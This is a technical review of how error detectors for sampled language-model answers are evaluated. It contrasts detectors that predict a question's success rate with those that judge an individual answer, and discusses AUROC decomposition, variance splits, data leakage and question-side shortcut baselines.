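# What error detectors predict in sampled language model output: a wrong answer or a question the model cannot answer

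## Sampled answers, error detectors and their two possible targets

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes by sampling at random from probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. An error detector is a program that scores how likely a model's answer is to be correct. Some detectors use only the text. Others use the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and these detectors often separate right answers from wrong ones far better than chance. It is less clear whether a low score from them predicts that the model usually fails on the question or that this particular answer is wrong.

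Suppose someone asks a language model ten times, with the same wording and settings, which city in 1990 became the first in the UK to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow. The model answers Glasgow seven times, York twice and Edinburgh once, and answer 4 is one of the Yorks. Saying that the model is right 70% of the time is a fair description of how it does on this question, but that figure applies equally to all ten answers, so it doesn't help identify answer 4 as wrong. Someone who knew only that figure would bet that answer 4 was right, as they would for any other answer.

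### How a model samples an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws the token that marks the end. Each draw changes the probabilities for the next, so once the software has drawn "York", the text will usually continue with a sentence about York. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn.

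The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and the model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. If answers were sampled with these probabilities, about one in eighty would be "Volvo".

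Resampling means drawing several answers to the same question from the same model. A mixed question is one whose samples include both correct and incorrect answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, drew 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large public set of trivia questions. On some questions the model was mostly right with occasional errors. On others it gave one wrong answer most often but still gave the right one at least once.

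### The two targets

Let x be a question and Y the correctness label of one sampled answer, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The success rate p(x) is the probability that Y = 1 for an answer sampled from a given model at fixed settings. Changing the model, prompt or temperature can change p(x). We can't observe p(x) directly, but we can estimate it from repeated samples. Seven correct answers out of ten give an estimate of 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.14, and thirty samples would reduce that error to about 0.08.

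A detector with the per-question target predicts p(x), which is the same for every answer to the question. A detector with the per-sample target predicts Y for one particular answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) formalizes this difference by treating a model's attempts at a problem as independent draws with one shared success probability, and calls a predictor question-only if its score depends only on the problem. Such a predictor must give answers 4 and 5 the same score. It can still perform well on a test that mixes many problems, because hard problems supply most of the wrong answers and easy ones most of the right ones.

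Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A confidence score gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated because its probabilities match the observed frequencies. It would classify 95% of answers correctly if used as an error detector with a cut-off of 0.5. But it can't help choose among several answers to the same question, because it gives them all the same score.

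The two targets differ only on mixed questions. At temperature zero a question has one answer, so its success rate p(x) is either 0 or 1, and predicting the success rate is the same task as predicting the label. Much of the research on detectors has used that setting. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used it in *No Answer Needed*, and they note in a footnote that at any higher temperature the label is partly random, so their detector, which sees only the question, could not predict it perfectly.

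### Hidden states and probes

A language model computes the probabilities for the next token by passing every token in the text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for each token, which is a list of numbers, thousands long in a typical model. A hidden state is identified by its layer and its token. These models process text in one direction, so the state at a given token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The state at the last token of a question therefore helps determine the probabilities for the first token of the answer, but it doesn't depend on which token is then sampled.

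A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. They ask the model questions with known answers and give each response a label Y, correct or incorrect, either by matching it against the reference answer or by having a second model grade it. They also save the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token. Then they fit weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones, where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression, and the probe is called linear because it relies on a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes this method as standard practice and the last token of the answer as the most common place to take the hidden state.

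An even simpler method needs no fitting. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took the model's hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had produced anything. They averaged the states for questions the model went on to answer correctly, averaged those for questions it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new question's score is how far its state lies along that direction. As few as 160 examples gave robust performance on trivia, but the direction found there did not carry over to mathematical word problems.

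Neither training recipe determines which target the probe learns. Even a probe trained on individually graded answers can at best approximate p(x) if its input mostly reflects how hard the question is. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic probe on the hidden state after the model's written reasoning, just before its final answer. Asked the City of Culture question, the open model Qwen3-14B wrongly answered York and put its confidence at 85 out of 100. The probe gave the answer 0.665. That score is too high for a wrong answer, but it would be an excellent estimate of the success rate if the model gets the question right about two times in three.

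### P(IK) and P(True)

The distinction has been in the literature since at least *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied both kinds of score on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters.

They called one score P(IK), for the probability that "I know". The researchers added an extra output to the model, called a value head, and read the score from it at the last token of the question, before the model had produced an answer. To get labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and graded them all. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The training penalty is smallest when the output for that question equals 20/30, so the head learns to predict the fraction of samples that are correct. They called this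 fraction "ground truth P(IK)", and it is an estimate of p(x). Unlike with a probe, they retrained the whole model along with the new output.

The P(IK) score changed with the contents of the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

Kadavath and colleagues also noted that a model's success rate is an imperfect measure of what it knows. They credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]?", which a model picking numbers in that range at random would get right about three times in four. They were also concerned that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general rather than what a particular model knows, so they compared two models of equal size trained on different text. On questions that only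 model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's score therefore contained some information about that model in particular, but the gaps of five to seven points are small.

P(True) evaluates an existing answer and required no training. The researchers sampled an answer, then showed the model the question with that answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to (A). The researchers used correctness labels only to check the results and, in some versions of the prompt, to provide worked examples. Without worked examples, the scores tended to be near 50% and were poorly calibrated. Twenty examples improved calibration, and showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped on short-answer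 tasks.

P(True) is meant to predict whether a particular sampled answer is correct, but it may instead predict whether the model can answer the question. A model could give a low P(True) to every answer to an obscure question, right or wrong, and still do well on average. Kadavath and colleagues compare correct and incorrect samples in histograms that pool answers to many questions, so the histograms cannot rule this out.

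### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in a response

A year later, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) gave the two quantities separate names in *Generating with Confidence*. Uncertainty, U(x), depends only on the input and describes how widely the model's possible responses spread. Confidence, C(x, s), depends on the input and on one response s. In a bell curve, the width corresponds to uncertainty, and the closeness of one value to the centre corresponds to confidence. Lin and colleagues objected that earlier work had ignored this difference and used U(x) to predict whether a particular response was correct.

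Their own measures need only text. They sample several responses, score how similar each pair is, and compute both quantities from the similarities. A simple version, applied to the ten City of Culture answers, counts two answers as similar (1) if they name the same city and dissimilar (0) if not. The confidence in a response is its average similarity to all ten, including itself: 0.7 for each Glasgow, 0.2 for each York and 0.1 for Edinburgh. The uncertainty is one minus the average over all pairs, or 0.46. It is a single number for the whole question, whereas confidence can differ between answers. Here the correct answer, Glasgow, has the highest confidence, but York would have scored 0.7 if the model had given that answer seven times.

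In their experiments with the LLaMA model on TriviaQA, keeping only the half of the questions with the lowest per-question uncertainty scores raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. Scores specific to each response were usually better for judging individual answers, but the advantage could be slight. For Llama 2 on the same questions, it was about a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale.

### What each detector has read

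Most error detectors today are called hallucination detectors. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) notes that methods under this label often address substantially different prediction problems, such as grading a whole response or locating the faulty words in it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) follows the common practice of sorting detectors by their access to the model. Black-box detectors use generated text, gray-box detectors also use token probabilities, and white-box detectors use internal representations such as hidden states. For distinguishing the two targets, a detector's access matters less than how much of the answer it has processed when it produces its score.

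| Detector | What it has read when it gives a score | Can different answers to one question get different scores? |
|---|---|---|
| P(IK), or a probe at the end of the question | The question | No |
| Probe just before the final answer | The question and any written reasoning | Yes, if the reasoning differs |
| Probe on the answer's own tokens or after them | The question, any reasoning and the answer | Yes |
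| Token probabilities | The question and the answer, token by token | Yes |
| P(True) | The question and the finished answer, sometimes with other samples | Yes |
| Spread among samples | Several answers, taken together | No |
| Agreement of one answer with the other samples | Several answers, and the place of this one among them | Yes |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and then measures their spread. Detectors that give one score per question remain common. In the comparison in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), every method except the proposed one and two rivals is of this type. Orgad and colleagues object to probes at the end of the question, which also give one score per question, because they miss cases where sampled answers differ in correctness.

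A "yes" in the last column means only that the scores can differ. The difference may be tiny or unrelated to correctness. For example, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that token-level certainty separates answers to different questions better than answers to the same one. Detectors can also disagree about the same answers. On the Volvo B58 question, the answer's own probability was much higher for BMW than for Volvo, and P(True) was slightly higher, at 0.941 to 0.926. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained on question-answer pairs scored Volvo higher, at 0.080 to 0.024. Both probe scores are low enough to serve as a warning about the question, and the difference between them indicates which answer to prefer. Gekhman and colleagues chose this single case as an illustration.

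### Three views

Researchers disagree about what such scores generally measure. The results of Xi and colleagues and of Bulut support the view that detectors respond mainly to the question, and succeed mostly by separating questions a model can answer from those it cannot. Orgad and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues present evidence that detectors also respond to the answer, well enough to rank a correct answer above incorrect ones to the same question. A third view is that a model that repeatedly fails a question often still has the knowledge to answer it. For 9% of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues tested, a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples, yet a probe on its hidden states ranked that answer above every wrong one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) count consistent failure under direct prompts as a lack of knowledge, but they document a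 related error, in which a model that reliably answers a question when asked directly gets it wrong under a different prompt with the same meaning, sometimes with high certainty.

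## Measuring the two targets separately

The usual test of an error detector can't show whether it detects wrong answers or questions the model cannot answer. Researchers collect answers to many questions, label each answer correct or incorrect, and report a single number for how well the detector's scores separate the two groups. A detector can do well by recognizing hard questions, wrong answers, or some of both.

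### AUROC and pairs of answers

That number is usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5, and scores that put every correct answer above every incorrect one give 1.

Pooled AUROC draws these pairs from the answers to all questions together. In some pairs both answers respond to the same question, such as a Glasgow and a York from the ten City of Culture answers. Let λ be the share of such pairs. The within-question AUROC is the detector's success rate on them, and the between-question AUROC is its success rate on all other pairs. Every pair counts equally in the pooled figure, which is therefore a weighted average, as Bulut points out:

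pooled = λ · within + (1 − λ) · between

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* illustrates the identity with a model that answers two questions ten times each. The model gets the easy question right nine times and the hard one right once. A detector scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0. Pairing each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs. The 18 same-question pairs are all ties, worth half a point each, for 9 points. Of the other 82 pairs, the detector ranks 81 correctly. It misranks only the pair made up of the correct answer to the hard question and the incorrect answer to the easy one. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.9, although the detector cannot distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

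Any question-only score has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5 because it is constant within a question, which makes every same-question pair a tie. If a study collects just one answer per question, there are no same-question pairs, so λ is zero and the pooled AUROC equals the between-question AUROC. Bulut concludes that a pooled AUROC from such a study, however high, cannot by itself show that a detector responds to the individual answer.

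Collecting more answers to each question barely changes this. The number of same-question pairs grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the total number of pairs grows with the square of the number of questions. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, different-question pairs made up 99.05% of all pairs on average. One score tested there had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but ranked only 58.3% of same-question pairs correctly. Perfect ranking within every question would have raised the pooled AUROC by roughly 0.004.

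The between-question AUROC isn't a clean measure of the per-question target either, because a detector that graded every answer perfectly would also rank every pair of answers to different questions correctly. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* measures the per-question target more directly. It averages a detector's scores over all answers to each question and compares these averages with the fractions of correct answers. The comparison uses a concordance index, which is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher fraction correct also has the higher average score.

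### How much of the variation lies within questions

A second identity gives the amount of per-sample variation there is to predict. The variance of the correctness label Y over all questions and answers splits into two terms:

Var(Y) = Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

Var(p(x)) measures how much success rates differ between questions. The other term is the average of p(1 − p) over questions, where p(1 − p) is the variance of a single label when the success rate is p. For a single question, p(1 − p) is zero if the model always or never gets it right, and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. The split into these two terms follows from the law of total variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies this law to language models' benchmark scores and calls the two terms data variance and prediction variance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports Var(p(x)) as a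 share of the total variance, which is called the intraclass correlation coefficient.

The within-question term also limits how accurately a detector can predict errors from the question alone. A detector that outputs exactly p(x) for every answer has an expected squared error of E[p(x)(1 − p(x))], which is the lowest possible without information about the particular answer.

In a hypothetical large population of questions, the model's success rate is 0.95 for 45% of them, 0.05 for another 45%, and 0.5 for the remaining 10%. Half of all answers are correct, so the total variance in correctness is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The within-question variance is 0.9 × 0.0475 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.068. About 27% of the total variance is therefore within questions, and a detector that reads only the question cannot predict it.

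Among the correct answers, 85.5% belong to easy questions, 10% to the middle group and 4.5% to hard ones. Among the incorrect answers, the percentages for easy and hard are swapped. If every answer's score is p(x), a randomly drawn correct answer outscores a randomly drawn incorrect one 90.2% of the time and ties with it 8.7% of the time, which gives a pooled AUROC of about 0.95.

A detector that never reads an answer can therefore reach a pooled AUROC of 0.95 here, and a perfect detector would gain only another 0.05. More than a quarter of the variance is still unexplained at 0.95, although the pooled AUROC alone makes the task look nearly finished. The two identities are connected. When every question has the same number of sampled answers, λ equals the within-question share of the variance divided by the number of questions. With 100 questions like these, λ would be about 0.0027.

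Researchers have to estimate the success rates, and estimates from few answers exaggerate how much questions differ. The variance of the fraction correct among k answers exceeds the variance of p(x) by the within-question term divided by k. With two answers per question, the variance between questions in the example would appear to be 0.216 instead of 0.182. Researchers who ignored this would attribute 14% of the total variance to differences within questions, about half the true share.

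### Within-Question Discrimination

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in a task that depends entirely on comparing answers to the same question. Self-consistency, a common way to improve a model's accuracy on reasoning problems, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most frequent answer. They replaced this plain vote with a weighted one, in which chains with higher confidence scores count for more.

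They also proposed a measure of what such a vote needs, Within-Question Discrimination (WQD). It pairs each correct answer with each incorrect answer to the same question, pools the pairs across the dataset, and gives the percentage in which the correct answer has the higher score. This is the within-question AUROC with every pair weighted equally, except in how it treats ties. The published formula gives a tie no credit, so a constant score would get 0% instead of 50%. Their results, which include a score with only two possible values, make sense only if they counted each tie as half or left ties out.

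The experiment covered nine open models of 2 to 123 billion parameters and four datasets: two of mathematics problems, one of exam questions and one of mixed reasoning tasks. It sampled 30 answers to each question and compared four confidence scores. Binary verbal confidence is the model's own rating of its finished answer as 0 or 1, and the graded version is a rating from 0 to 100. Response probability is the probability of the whole response, adjusted for length. P(True) uses the same prompt as binary verbal confidence, but its score is the probability the model assigns to "1", not the digit it writes.

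Researchers measure calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of zero means perfect calibration. The saving is the percentage fewer answers a weighted vote needs to match the accuracy of a plain vote. On average, a plain vote needed 18.6 answers to match a vote over ten answers weighted by P(True), a saving of 46%.

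| Confidence score | WQD | Saving in samples | Calibration error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 62.3% | 46% | 0.030 | 0.182 |
| Response probability | 59.0% | 31% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| Verbal confidence, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 30% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Binary verbal confidence | 52.2% | 10% | 0.005 | 0.187 |

Binary verbal confidence had the best calibration but was the least useful for voting. Ranking the four scores by WQD gives the same order as ranking them by savings. Four scores are only modest evidence, but the match would be expected even without the experiment, because a vote compares answers to the same question. The comparison between binary verbal confidence and P(True) is more informative because both use the same prompt. Most of the information about individual answers was in small differences in probability, which were lost in rounding to 0 or 1.

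Overall, even P(True) ranked fewer than two in three pairs correctly. Its WQD exceeded 50% in all 36 combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 53.5% for the largest Qwen model on the mixed reasoning tasks to 81.4% for a mid-sized Mistral model on grade-school mathematics. In one model examined more closely, P(True) was more likely to order a pair correctly when its two scores were further apart. However, the signal was too weak to replace voting, since picking the most confident of ten answers was no more accurate than a plain vote over about five.

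Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked two people to look for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses, without seeing the scores or the correct answers. They found them in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. The most common sign was a final answer that matched none of the options. At least part of what P(True) measured was therefore visible in the text.

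### Two sound designs

There are two ways to show that a detector responds to the particular answer. One is to fit a baseline predictor that uses only the question, then add the detector's score and measure how much the predictions improve on new questions. This works even with one answer per question, and Bulut notes that it is the only option in that case.

The result depends on how well the baseline captures question difficulty. The detector can pick up any difficulty the baseline misses, and the improvement will then look like information about the answer. Bulut's baseline consisted of a human difficulty rating, the topic, the identity of the model and simple counts from the problem text, such as its length and number of equations. A probe on the model's hidden state at the end of the question would be a stricter comparison, as Bulut acknowledges. However, a strong baseline leaves little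 room for improvement. In the population described above, even a perfect detector could add only 0.05 to the pooled AUROC, and a small study could easily miss the smaller gain from a weaker detector.

The alternative is to compare correct and incorrect answers to the same mixed question, so that difficulty is the same for both. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers subtracted each problem's average hidden state from the hidden states of all attempts at it, which prevents the probe from learning which problems are hard. Their probe was the difference between the averages for successful and failed attempts, like the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used. They tested it on problems not used to fit it and averaged the AUROC over mixed problems.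 They chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, which biases the result upward.

Ordinary training rewards a probe mainly for separating questions, so a poor within-question result can mean either that the hidden states contain no information about the particular answer or that the probe did not learn to use it. Bulut found slightly more information about the particular answer after subtracting each problem's average in the same way.

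Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, applied both designs to one detector. The study used synthetic logic questions and Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added simple facts about the question to the token probabilities, and this baseline predicted correctness as well as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states to the baseline improved it by about 0.05, with a confidence interval that included zero. But when Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time.

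These results are compatible. The baseline comparison measures how much a detector adds across all questions, where the facts about difficulty already provide most of the predictive power, while the same-question comparison removes differences in difficulty. But the 74% comes from only 73 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the uncertainty would be about ten percentage points in either direction.

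A within-question AUROC above 0.5 also doesn't show what the detector responds to. The detector may favour the model's most frequent answer, which is why Xi and colleagues included answer frequency as a comparison. It may also detect that an answer is unfinished. When Kirin allowed the model 224 tokens per answer on grade-school mathematics, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct. Many of the errors at 224 tokens were answers cut off by the limit.

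### Splits and leave-one-out scores

Several answers to the same question are not independent examples, and if a study treats them as independent, a probe can score well by memorization. Suppose researchers divide the ten City of Culture answers at random between training and test data. The training data may contain five Glasgows labelled correct and one York labelled incorrect, with the other four answers in the test data. The probe can then learn that Glasgow is right for this question and score well both in the pooled comparison and within the question. Neither score measures how well it would do on a question it was not trained on.

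The remedy is to keep all answers to a question on the same side of the split. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) applies this rule to every step of fitting and tuning, including the choice of cut-offs, because differently worded answers can still share a format and cues about difficulty. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* reports that the released code of HARP, a recent detector based on hidden states, instead splits by answer. Kirin reports that a similar leak inflated the results of an earlier paper and of earlier versions of the same one.

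Putting different questions in the training and test sets may not be enough if several of them concern the same thing. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors on questions about scientists. A small neural network trained on the hidden states of the open model Mistral had an AUROC of 0.681 when all questions about a person stayed on one side of the split. With a random split, its AUROC rose to 0.867. A different method on the same model rose only from 0.824 to 0.846, so a random split would have reversed the ranking of the two detectors.

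The leave-one-out pass rate, a popular estimate of difficulty, has a different problem. It scores each answer by the fraction of the other answers to the same question that are correct. In the City of Culture example, seven of ten answers are correct. Each correct answer, Glasgow, scores 0.67 because six of the other nine are correct. An incorrect answer, such as York, scores 0.78 because seven of the other nine are correct. Every incorrect answer therefore scores higher than every correct one, and the within-question AUROC is 0 by arithmetic alone. Bulut warns against reading this as evidence of anything, since the value that indicates no per-sample information is still 0.5. Estimating the success rate from a separate batch of answers avoids the problem, because all the answers under test then get the same score.

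### Weighting and the choice of questions

Studies also differ in how they average over mixed questions. With 30 answers per question, a question with 15 correct answers contributes 225 pairs and a question with 29 contributes 29. WQD weights every pair equally, so evenly split questions count the most. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* mainly weights every question equally, which gives more weight to questions whose result may depend on a single wrong answer. This choice can noticeably change the result. The score that ranked 58.3% of same-question pairs correctly averages 61.5% when every question has equal weight.

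Medical statisticians faced the same problem earlier, with patients in place of answers and hospitals in place of questions. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) studied a model that predicts death after a brain injury, using data on 2,081 patients from 35 hospitals. For the same predictions, the within-hospital figure was 0.75 when every hospital counted equally and 0.84 when hospitals with more precise estimates counted for more. The paper recommended a method that also estimates how much performance varies, which gave an average of 0.77 and a 95% range of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new hospital. Similarly, an error detector can work well on a few questions even if its average is close to 0.5.

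That makes the number of mixed questions more important than the number of answers. Bulut's within-question analysis used 5,632 answers, but they came from only 22 problems. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions, as Kirin does, because resampling individual answers would make the result look much more certain than it is. The same-question comparison is also harder when a model rarely fails. Kirin's comparison was inconclusive on grade-school mathematics, where the model was right about 95% of the time.

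Whether a question counts as mixed also depends on how many answers researchers sample. A question with a success rate of 0.95 has a 40% chance of producing at least one wrong answer in ten samples and a 79% chance in thirty. In the population described above, 46% of questions would be mixed with ten samples each and 81% with thirty. Two studies of the same model and dataset can therefore compute a within-question AUROC on quite different sets of questions.

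Restricting the analysis to mixed questions also changes the per-question results, because it removes the questions that are easiest to tell apart. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question were mixed. Dropping the rest lowered the same score's concordance index from 0.740 to 0.666, much closer to its within-question AUROC of 0.615. A fair comparison of the two targets therefore needs the same questions for both. Including questions with only wrong responses can favour detectors that recognize hard questions. The test sets in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* include every question on which all ten responses were wrong, and those responses can be paired only with correct answers to other questions.

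Leaving such questions out also excludes many wrong answers from the evaluation. In the population described above, with ten samples per question, about 54% of all wrong answers belong to questions the model got wrong all ten times. A within-question AUROC does not measure how well a detector handles those errors.

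## The view that detectors mainly read the question

On this view, an error detector mostly measures how hard a question is for the model and carries little information about the particular answer. If so, a predictor that sees only the question should do almost as well as one that also sees the answer. A detector's scores should also lose most of their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones when all the answers are to the same question. Experiments on several models and tasks at least partly support both predictions.

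### Predicting success before an answer exists

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested their probe, which uses only the hidden state at the end of the question, on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they found one direction using TriviaQA questions and applied it without refitting to questions about notable people's birth years, the countries cities are in, the winners of Olympic events, and simple sums, and to word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics exercises.

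Their main comparison was with a predictor that does not use the tested model's internals. A separate OpenAI model converts the text of the question into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. A logistic regression, also trained on trivia, then predicts from this list whether the tested model will answer correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

| Questions | Trivia direction in the model's hidden states | Embedding of the question text |
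|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Year of birth | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Country of a city | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Olympic winners | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple sums | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On new trivia questions, the embedding did better than the direction for five of the six models. Someone who knows only a question's wording and how the model did on similar questions can therefore predict errors about as well as a simple probe. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the hidden states were usually more useful, which suggests they contain information about what each model knows that isn't in the topic and wording.

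The trivia direction worked on simple sums but did not transfer to word problems. When the researchers found a separate direction for each dataset, each worked reasonably well on new questions from that dataset. The hidden state at the end of a word problem therefore does contain information about whether the model will answer correctly, but the trivia direction does not capture it.

Individual scores on the birth-year questions seem to reflect how well known the person is. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were for Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin. Its answer for A. A. Milne also scored high, but it gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

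Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted the success rate itself. They sampled 50 answers to each problem from small Qwen models and 5 from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. One dataset has about 4,000 problems from a secondary-school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty rating based on how students did.

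Probes on the hidden states of two Qwen mathematics models predicted the models' success rates with a rank correlation of 0.64. A baseline that used only word frequencies reached 0.47, and one that used only problem length reached 0.27. The same hidden states predicted human difficulty ratings much better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.87. In tests with GPT-OSS-20B, however, the probes predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did at every level of reasoning effort, so they were not simply repeating human difficulty.

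The predictions got worse as the model reasoned for longer. The correlation for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. In another test, the probe predicted whether a majority vote over five answers would be correct. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. One explanation is that longer reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided when the question ends.

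Two details complicate this explanation. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort in the voting test, so much of the information was present in a form a linear probe couldn't use. The same kind of network predicted success rates very poorly, however, with a correlation of 0.11. The word-frequency baseline also declined, from 0.42 to 0.25 in the first test and from 0.68 to 0.58 in the second. That baseline doesn't use hidden states, so its decline must come from the labels. There were fewer failures to predict at high effort, and five samples give only a rough estimate of a success rate.

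A more direct test is to add the answer and see how much the predictions improve. In *FactCheckmate*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) trained one small neural network on hidden states from the question and another on hidden states from the question and the answer together. They balanced the training data so that about half of the answers were wrong. On NQ-open, a set of general-knowledge questions, the question alone gave between 70.2% and 78.6% accuracy across 15 models. Adding the answer raised accuracy by about three points on average, with gains ranging from under one point for Mistral 7B to almost nine for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. With 1,000 test questions, a gain of one or two points could be due to chance.

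On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam converted into open questions, the question alone gave over 90% for 14 of the 15 models. This is suspiciously high. If the conversion removed the options, a question starting with "Which of the following" would be nearly impossible to answer, and a detector could learn to recognize the phrase.

### How much a separate program can predict

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) lists several ways a detector can predict errors from the question alone. On ParaRel, a set of questions about factual relations, Llama 3 8B gets nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others, so a detector can do well by recognizing the domain. A detector can also use the question's format, because a guess is more likely to be right on a question with two options than on an open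 one. Faulty reference answers create another shortcut. If the reference lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader will mark other correct answers wrong, and a detector can learn that answers to this type of question are often marked wrong.

Finding and removing every shortcut by hand would be hard, so Seo and colleagues estimate their total effect with a measure called the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE).

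1. They put the questions to the model under study, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and mark each answer correct or incorrect.
2. They train a three-layer neural network to predict these labels from Llama's hidden state at the point where the answer begins. This is the detector whose AUROC they want to explain.
3. They pass the same questions through Sentence-BERT, a separate model that turns a text into an embedding. It has only 22.7 million parameters, so they assume that it can recognize topics and question types but holds very little factual knowledge.
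4. They train a second network of the same design to predict Llama's labels from the Sentence-BERT embeddings. The AUROC of this second network is the AQE.
5. They subtract the AQE from the detector's AUROC. They attribute the remainder to information about Llama itself.

They then repeated the procedure on versions of the datasets with fewer shortcuts, made by removing questions with two options, splitting the data so that the training and test questions came from different domains, or both.

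| Dataset | AQE | AUROC of the detector | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, different domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, both changes | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, different domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

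The paper also gives an AQE of 0.701 for HotpotQA and a remainder of 0.085 for Mintaka, which conflict with its other figures but do not change the overall result. On the original datasets, a program with no access to Llama achieved 56% to 84% of the detector's margin over chance. With fewer shortcuts, the detector's AUROC fell to about 0.7.

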